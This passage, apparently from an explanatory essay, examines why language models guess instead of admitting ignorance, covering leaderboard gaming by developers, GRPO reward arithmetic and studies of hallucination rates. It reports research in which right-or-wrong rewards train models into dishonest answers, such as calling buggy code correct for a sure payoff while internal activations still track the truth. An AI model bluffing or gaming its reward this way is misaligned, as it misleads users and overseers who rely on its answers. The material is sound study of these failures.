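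A model can overtake another with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues used training curves for five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to estimate that 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the ranking.

Making a model guess more could take even less effort. As the SimpleQA comparison showed, an instruction to guess can raise a model's accuracy without any training. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that is a way to overtake a rival with little effort. Unlike other ways of improving a score, though, guessing more has a limit, because no model can gain from it once they all answer every question.

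Scores in their model are deterministic, so a developer decides how much to spend but can't choose a riskier strategy, which is the choice that matters most for the economic view. The model supports the idea that ranking makes developers pursue points harder, but not that trailing developers accept gambles that lose points on average.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers want their models to beat rivals as often as possible. They used data from LM Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They found that developers improved more in categories where they lagged, and that the top of the ranking became more crowded over time. This suggests that developers respond to falling behind by investing in their weak areas, which is healthier than gambling,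 but luck can also affect the order more when the top is crowded.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Private testing lets developers benefit from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

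To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so luck alone could have moved the model several places. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

When a developer publishes only its best score, variation among versions becomes valuable, just as variation among attempts does under pass@k. If luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will on average score about 20 points above its true level.

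The same selection could make losing guesses much more attractive. Return to the model that is two points behind and guesses on nine questions, and suppose that its developer privately tests 27 versions whose guesses are independent. Each version still loses 1.8 points on average and has only a 10% chance of beating the leader. But the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.099)^{27} \approx 0.94.$$

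Versions of the same model would share many errors, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a developer that can hide failed attempts has far more reason to gamble than a contestant who gets only one try.

Developers can also benefit from luck on public leaderboards. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer that wants to be first benefits from submitting an extra copy of a model that has a real but uncertain chance of getting there. They compare each copy to another lottery ticket. If ten developers have equally good models and one submits five copies, that developer's chance of coming first rises from 10% to 36%.

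In simulations based on Arena data, a single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. Scores were so close that the top model would beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time. Similarly, *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that machine-learning contests with a fixed dataset reward submitting many entries and tuning by trial and error.

These studies are good evidence that rankings reward extra chances to get lucky. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, not against an answer key, so the studies can't show whether the winning models guess more when they don't know a fact.

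### Falling behind in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to testing risk-taking. Participants played as AI developers in pairs. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

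The data didn't support the main predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind and less likely when ahead. In the full statistical model, position had a significant effect only after controlling for each participant's first choice, and then barely ($p = 0.048$, versus $p = 0.113$ without that control). The opponent's previous move was a more reliable predictor, as participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had.

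The payoffs may explain some of this. As Pham and colleagues describe the game, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The loser kept their earnings however many risks they had taken, so a player who expected to lose had little reason to play safe.

The experiment is weak evidence that developers who fall behind take more risks. Every participant was in a race, so it can't show how they would have behaved without one. It is no evidence that the developers' models bluff, because no participant had to choose between answering a question and admitting ignorance.

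### Changing the ranking and nothing else

A direct test would train identical copies of one model on the same questions, with the same one-point penalty for errors. Some copies would learn to maximize their total score on a batch of questions, and others only to finish ahead of a fixed rival. Every copy would see the rival's lead in the prompt. Researchers would separately estimate each copy's chance of being right on each question, for example by asking it repeatedly, and then count how often it answered when that chance was below 50%.

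If marking alone explains bluffing, the copies trained to win and the copies trained on total score should give about the same number of these answers. If ranking adds something, the copies trained to win should give more of them when slightly behind and fewer when slightly ahead, while the rival's lead shouldn't affect the copies trained on total score.

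## Does training on right-or-wrong rewards teach models to bluff?

A training reward changes a model directly, while a leaderboard can change it only through its developer. The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If this reward teaches models to bluff, we should see the incentive in a single training step, and models should abstain less often after training.

### Eight answers to one question

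Suppose a model in GRPO training responds to the same question eight times. Two responses are right, four are wrong, and two are "I don't know". If right answers earn 1 and all other responses earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Standard GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

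| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | +3.46 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −2.31 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.15 |

The update discourages each wrong answer as much as each abstention. But the six answers include the two right ones, so their combined advantage is +1.15, compared with −1.15 for the two abstentions. The update therefore favors answering over abstaining, even though four of the six answers were wrong.

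That does little harm on this question. In an idealized update, all the responses that earned 0 become less common in the same proportion, so the model abstains less but is also wrong less often. If right answers rise from 25% to 40% of responses, wrong ones fall from 50% to 40% and abstentions from 25% to 20%.

If all eight responses fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds for any group containing only errors and abstentions. The reward therefore never directly favors a wrong answer over "I don't know", but it also gives the model no reason to prefer "I don't know" on the questions where that would be the best response.

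Training can, however, reinforce lucky guesses. If a model picks blindly among four options, 90% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one right answer. If exactly one response is right, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success especially strongly. If a model guesses birthdays blindly, only about 2% of groups will contain a right answer. As with tests, multiple-choice questions should therefore encourage blind guessing much more than open-ended ones.

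RLVR can cause bluffing on questions the model never gets right only if the habit of answering spreads from other questions. That is plausible because the same parameters produce every response. An update that makes the model more likely to commit to an answer in algebra may also make it more likely to commit to one in history. If the model always gets the history question wrong, the reward does nothing to counteract this.

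### When a sure payoff beats an honest attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spread while studying when RLVR makes a model dishonest. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Or it can answer CORRECT, which testing can never fully confirm. The reward is $b$ for CORRECT, whether or not it is true, and $r$ for BUGGY if the counterexample works.

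On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays, while the honest answer pays only with probability $p$, the chance of finding a working counterexample. This reverses the situation with factual questions, where the bluff is the gamble. GRPO favors whichever response pays more on average, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of their code models found a working counterexample 73.5% of the time, and the reward for answering CORRECT was 0.3. Training should therefore preserve honesty if the reward for a working counterexample is more than about 0.41 (0.3 / 0.735).

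That comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training on those pushes the model toward CORRECT, and the push spreads to buggy functions. If a model calls a function buggy with probability $h$, the push from that function is proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is close to zero once the model nearly always gives the same verdict. Adding up the pushes, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy functions when

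$$W_t(\tilde{p}r-b) - sW_oc > 0.$$

Here $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy and the correct functions, $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted by $h(1-h)$, and $c$ is how much less BUGGY pays than CORRECT on a correct function. The coupling $s$ compares how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy function moves it. Dividing by $W_t b$ gives the paper's condition:

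$$\frac{\tilde{p}r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{sW_oc}{W_tb}.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov estimated $s$ at between 0.89 and 1.03 in the four models where they measured it, so an update on one kind of item moved the verdict on the other kind about as much as on its own. This is good evidence that a habit of answering can spread from one kind of item to another. But these models had just learned a narrow task in which a single word at the start of the answer gave the verdict, so the coupling between algebra and history may be much weaker.

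They tested the simpler condition, $pr/b > 1$, by training models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters in seven settings. Four used logic puzzles in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A run "survived" if the model gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and "collapsed" if it did so at most 20% of the time.

| Setting | $p$ before training | Nearest $pr/b$ where every run collapsed | Nearest $pr/b$ where every run survived |
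|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. Below 1, the rule was too pessimistic in two settings, because models can improve during training. On the two-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, bluffing became more common at first, but the model's success rate at honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. All four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random,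 at the model's original success rate. All four lottery runs collapsed. This is the race in the paper's title, in which honest attempts have to succeed often enough to be worth making before the model stops making them.

Before running the three-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they also recorded a prediction that each of three runs had a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none survived.

The fuller condition explains why runs with a ratio just above 1 can start badly. At a ratio of 1.25, one code model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% before climbing to 39%. In a run that trained only on buggy programs, which removes $\kappa$, detection reached 92% within ten steps, but the model soon called every correct program buggy too. Rewarding BUGGY too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and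 74%.

After honesty collapsed on the two-step puzzles, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could still separate true conclusions from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99, so the training had changed the model's answers more than its internal representations.

The school mathematics runs address this question most directly. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $L$ points. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering every problem should score better than always abstaining as long as $L$ is below $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.3$. With a quarter of that penalty, two runs abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems. With four times that penalty, both abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

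So what the model learned from problems it often got wrong spread to problems it always got right. Under a 0/1 reward, the same kind of spread would favor answering. But Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test a zero penalty, and the original model abstained on only 2% of problems, so abstention could not have fallen much. Many of the other results come from a single run. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold on the two-step puzzles to about 0.77, but under a 0/1 reward it doesn't change which responses GRPO favors.

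### Refusal rates before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used models that did sometimes refuse to answer before this training. They trained four open-weight models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, so their result isn't specific to GRPO.

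They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key fact missing. Refusal rates fell after training in all four models on all three test sets, mostly to below 10%. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

Song and colleagues also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Although the only unanswerable problems it had seen were mathematical, it also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after the original training. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

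Always refusing would have been a poor way to earn this reward. A model that refused every problem would earn an average of 0.1 per problem. One that answered every problem would earn $0.9p$, where $p$ is the share of answerable problems it got right, so it would earn more whenever $p$ was over 11%. The model did best by telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones. But the tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics and some physics, so they don't show whether the model also started refusing factual questions it could have answered.

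Both versions of the training used rewards of 1 and 0. The important difference is that "I don't know" never earned a point in the original version but sometimes did in the other. The claim that right-or-wrong rewards cause bluffing is therefore too simple, because it leaves out whether training ever rewards admitting ignorance.

Gao and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, again with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

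| Model | Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | After | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Before | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | After | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining and became more accurate, but Llama made fewer errors while Qwen made more. Llama's accuracy rose by 17.6 percentage points, much more than it could have gained by answering the 6% of questions it used to skip. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Llama's score would rise from −16.6 to +12.6 per 100 questions, while Qwen's would fall from −21.5 to −26.0.

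Qwen also stopped abstaining on questions outside its training set. It abstained on 21.8% of a set of biomedical questions before training and on none afterward. This fits the mechanism described above, in which practice on some questions changes how the model responds to others.

Both models also stopped abstaining without reinforcement learning, when Gao and colleagues trained them to imitate correct answers, and they made more errors than after GRPO. But within GRPO, the reward affects abstention. With a −1 reward for errors, the same Llama model abstained on 53.6% of the questions.

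### Which stage of training removes abstention

Released models usually go through several kinds of training, so comparing only the first and last versions can lead researchers to attribute a change to the wrong kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Tülu 3 saved after each training stage. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, for example because they lack essential details, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

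Tülu 3's abstention on these questions generally improved after it learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell after the RLVR stage, which used mathematics and instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version. Comparing successive stages of one model gives stronger evidence than comparing unrelated models, but the RLVR stage changed the questions as well as the reward.

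The better-known result from *AbstentionBench* is that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. This figure comes from two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. Both learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models, not from a verifiable reward, so the result doesn't show that a 0/1 reward reduces abstention.

Training one model to imitate another may pass on a habit that RLVR created in the other model. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how often several models left factual questions unanswered. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on questions that all the models in a family attempted. The number of test questions differed between families, so the counts of unanswered questions are comparable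 only within a family.

| Family | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | After imitating R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | After reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
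| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | After imitating R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | After reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than V3. It was also better calibrated and more accurate on the questions both models attempted, but Tu and colleagues note that its accuracy was modest on the questions only R1 attempted. R1 therefore seems to know or recall more than V3, but also to guess more.

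The Qwen models stopped abstaining almost entirely when they were trained to imitate R1. Reinforcement learning then barely changed how often they abstained and slightly improved their calibration. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would wrongly blame reinforcement learning for nearly all of the change. The reluctance to abstain may still have originated in R1's own training, but the data can't establish that.

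### Newer models and longer reasoning

Reduced abstention also seems to occur in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining when a question lacked essential information, and they often reasoned for at least as long about such questions as about answerable ones.

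Longer reasoning can reduce abstention even without further training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline robot instructions that were impossible or ambiguous, such as a request for an object that wasn't in the picture. Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested each of 13 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the model's parameters and the questions the same. When the models had no access to a search system, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of that drop came from models rejecting the question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know, which can be a confident error but isn't an invented answer.

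With a search system, turning reasoning on raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven. So reasoning doesn't inevitably make models less willing to abstain. The comparison can't show the effect of training rewards, because each model's parameters were the same with reasoning on or off.

A right-or-wrong reward might also make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Damani and colleagues also found that a plain 0/1 reward produced the worst calibration of the methods they compared. These results conflict with the improvement from V3 to R1. V3 and R1 are much larger models, but many things changed between them, so the smaller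 experiments are better evidence about the reward's effect.

A model that answers when it should abstain may still detect that something is wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in models' reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In such cases, at least part of the problem is that the model answers despite these signs of uncertainty, and a better reward might change that.

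### Evidence that RLVR isn't always to blame

Some models become more accurate after reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions. The four models trained first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate on both sets. Models given only one of these kinds of training tended to become less accurate.

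However, accuracy can't show whether training taught the models to bluff. A model can raise its accuracy by guessing more, so the improvement in those four models doesn't show that they bluffed less. The declines are more informative because extra guessing wouldn't cause them, but they may reflect lost knowledge or poor reasoning instead of bluffing.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that R1 hallucinates much more often than V3, and that several other reasoning models hallucinate much more often than their counterparts. The researchers traced most of the 200 errors they examined to incorrect reasoning steps. Many of these errors may therefore be honest mistakes. A reward for admitting ignorance would prevent them only if the model could detect them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of complete post-training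 on hallucination as still under debate.

Other evidence suggests that bluffing can come from the example answers models learn from before reinforcement learning. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,468 human-written conversations, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. It refused four times, and evidence supported 36% of its claims. They then edited the training answers to remove claims that the original model couldn't consistently recall. The retrained model refused 252 times, and evidence supported 56% of the claims in its remaining biographies, but it gave about half as many supported claims in total.

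That experiment used no reinforcement learning, so imitating answers that contain unfamiliar facts is enough to teach a model to invent things. Becker and colleagues report that matching the training answers to what the model already knew also reduced hallucinations in a second model, OLMo 3 7B. Some of the bluffing in models trained with RLVR may therefore come from the earlier imitation stage.

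### A comparison that changes only the reward

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because data, rewards and optimization change together. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Song and colleagues avoid much of this problem. They show that a 0/1 reward can nearly eliminate abstention in small models when "I don't know" never earns a point. But no single experiment separates the effect of the penalty for errors from the effect of the choice of questions, and none tests the largest models.

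In a better experiment, researchers would train four copies of a model that often abstains, two on answerable questions only and two on a mix of answerable and unanswerable ones. Within each pair, one copy would get 0 for both errors and abstentions on answerable questions, while the other would lose a point for each error. "I don't know" would earn a point on unanswerable questions. Everything else, including the prompts and the amount of training, would stay the same, and researchers would repeat each run several times.

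They would count bluffs before and after training, using the model's estimated chance of being right on each question, as in the proposed experiment on ranking. If the lack of a penalty for errors is the main cause, the copies trained without one should bluff more in both pairs. If the lack of unanswerable questions is the main cause, both copies in the first pair should bluff more than either copy in the second. A fifth copy, trained with random rewards, would show whether training reduces abstention even when rewards don't depend on correctness.

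The result would still be hard to apply to commercial models, because leading developers have mostly not disclosed their reward functions. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed effects when they changed the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, but they couldn't see how the setting worked. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when it wasn't told to guess, so its training didn't eliminate abstention. OpenAI might have rewarded admissions of ignorance, included unanswerable questions, or restored abstention at a later stage, but outsiders can't tell which.

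## Do leaderboard winners guess more?

Outsiders can't see most developers' training rewards, but they can measure how often released models guess. If choosing models by accuracy favors guessing, the most accurate models should often give wrong answers where more cautious models abstain. The best public data on this come from AA-Omniscience, the factual test in Artificial Analysis' index, because it reports accuracy and wrong answers separately.

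### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources for the original test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The agent filtered out ambiguous and easy ones, to leave facts that only an expert would know. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a number, and models have to answer from memory, without web search.

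The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to an open rubric, although it doesn't state the size of the penalty. A model that guesses goes against its instructions, so the test's rules can't explain the guessing. The model may overestimate what it knows, or training may have given it a habit of answering.

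A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of each, the test's main score, now called the net score, is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

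The hallucination rate is a different fraction:

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it can be much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions answered wrongly, so Fable 5.2 answered 12% wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, which makes its hallucination rate $12/21$, or about 57%. (The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.) Of its answers that were either right or wrong, only about 13% were wrong.

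A model with a lower hallucination rate can be much less reliable. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and of its answers that were graded right or wrong, about 58% were wrong. It knew few of the answers, but its hallucination rate was less than half of Fable 5.2's because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't know. Some of the lowest rates belong to tiny models for the same reason.

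The rate also isn't a count of bluffs, since it leaves out lucky guesses and includes confident mistakes.

### From 4% to 59%

The rates differ widely among the leading models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini 4 models at high effort. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from the calculation above.

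| Model | Effort setting | Date of figure | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | Late 2026 | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | Late 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28 October | 4% |

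Carbon appears twice because press reports about it seem to conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, gives its hallucination rate as 11%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives 4.2% without stating an effort level. The lower number matches the medium setting. If that is the setting Voss reported, both are right, and giving the same model more time to reason nearly tripled its rate. Fable 5.2's published scores imply a rate between 57% and 59% at each of its top three settings, so this doesn't happen with every model.

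The two most accurate models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they didn't get right. Carbon had the best overall result on AA-Omniscience when it came out in October, but both models later had higher accuracy than Carbon.

### The most accurate models since 2025

The same pattern holds further back. In this table, the wrong answers are a share of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

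| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (tied with Grok 4) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Each of these models guessed more than half the time when it lacked the right answer, although cautious models were available whenever one led. When GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, for example, Artificial Analysis also listed a version of Grok 4.20 that guessed in 17% of such cases. Later leaders still gave fewer wrong answers, down from about half of the questions to an eighth, because they answered more questions correctly.

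GPT-5.5's rate of 86% attracted attention in the spring, and some people misread it. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divided the 86% by the model's 57% accuracy and concluded that it gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% is a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, while accuracy is a share of all questions. The model answered about 37% of all questions wrong, so the correct ratio is $37/57$, or about 0.65.

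Even so, the April scores are the best example of a ranking that favors a guesser. In the table below, the accuracy of Opus 4.7 is estimated from its net score and reported rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | About 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 46% | About 20% | 36% | 26 |

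GPT-5.5 came first on accuracy and last on net score. With an error penalty of only 0.13 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have tied it. Similarly, a small penalty reversed the order of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA.

On SimpleQA, about one in eleven of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses was right. If all the wrong answers in this table were guesses with the same odds, lucky guesses would have added about 3.7 points to GPT-5.5's accuracy and 2.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Guessing would then explain most of GPT-5.5's two-point lead over Gemini but very little of its eleven-point lead over Opus 4.7, which must come mainly from greater knowledge. The odds could well differ on this test, but the estimate suggests that guessing determines the order only among models with similar knowledge.

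Across the whole field, more accurate models don't reliably guess more. Jackson and colleagues found models with every combination of high or low accuracy and high or low hallucination rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, was about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku but guessed more. A model that knows little doesn't reach the top of an accuracy leaderboard just by guessing often.

### After errors started to cost index points

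When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it argued that grading without an error penalty gives models "(and the labs training them)" an incentive to attempt every question. It added the test to its headline index in version 4, released in January 2026. If developers respond to that index, their later models should guess less.

| Developer | Before 2026 | Spring 2026 | September to November 2026 |
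|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: about 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 50% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: about 49% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Fable 5.1: about 73%; Claude Opus 5.5: 50%; Claude Fable 5.2: about 57% |

Google's rate fell steeply. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts the first drop at 38 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about one point at the same time (from 56% to 55%). The drop came very soon after the index changed, so Google had probably begun the work behind it before then. OpenAI's rate rose to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models show no clear decline. All three companies faced the new index at the same time, so the index alone can't explain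 such different changes.

Changes to the test make some of these comparisons unreliable. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades the answers, though it reports that most models' overall index scores moved by less than a point. In October, it replaced the test with version 1.1, which has half as many questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so the apparent increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may not be real. The fall from 92% to 51% is more reliable, because Artificial Analysis reported both figures together, before version 1.1. Accuracy rose by 4 points at the same time, so OpenAI got a model to guess less without losing right answers.

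Abstaining helped Google on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that the gains in the model's overall score were partly "driven by lower hallucinations". A month later, Carbon took first place by only one or two points, according to Huxiu. The hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index, so the gap between Carbon's 11% and Opus 5.5's 50% was worth $0.39 \times 5 \approx 2$ points. That is about as large as Carbon's lead, so Carbon may have taken first place because it guessed less.

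In November GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Carbon, even though Astra's higher rate lowered its score by about 2.4 points relative to Carbon's. A developer can make up that much with better results on the other tests.

### Everyday questions

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of obscure facts, so its rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots bluff in ordinary use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, provides a rough check. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

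Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Most of the recurring errors presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Those look more like honest mistakes than bluffs. Inconsistent answers would be a better sign of bluffing, and Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. The study asked only 22 questions, mostly on British civic life, so it can't rank developers by how much their models guess. But it suggests that a model with a 50% rate on expert trivia may seldom need to guess about things people commonly ask.

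### What a correlation can't settle

These numbers may mean that developers' choices matter more than leaderboards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on the same accuracy tests, yet their best models' rates range from 4% to 59%, so accuracy scoring doesn't force a developer to release a model that guesses.

The other reading is that, among the models developers choose to build, those that guess more still tend to rank higher on accuracy. All four of the accuracy leaders since November 2025 had rates above 50%, and in April the most accurate of three close rivals also gave by far the most wrong answers. Both readings can be true, because the first is about what developers can do, not which of their models rank highest.

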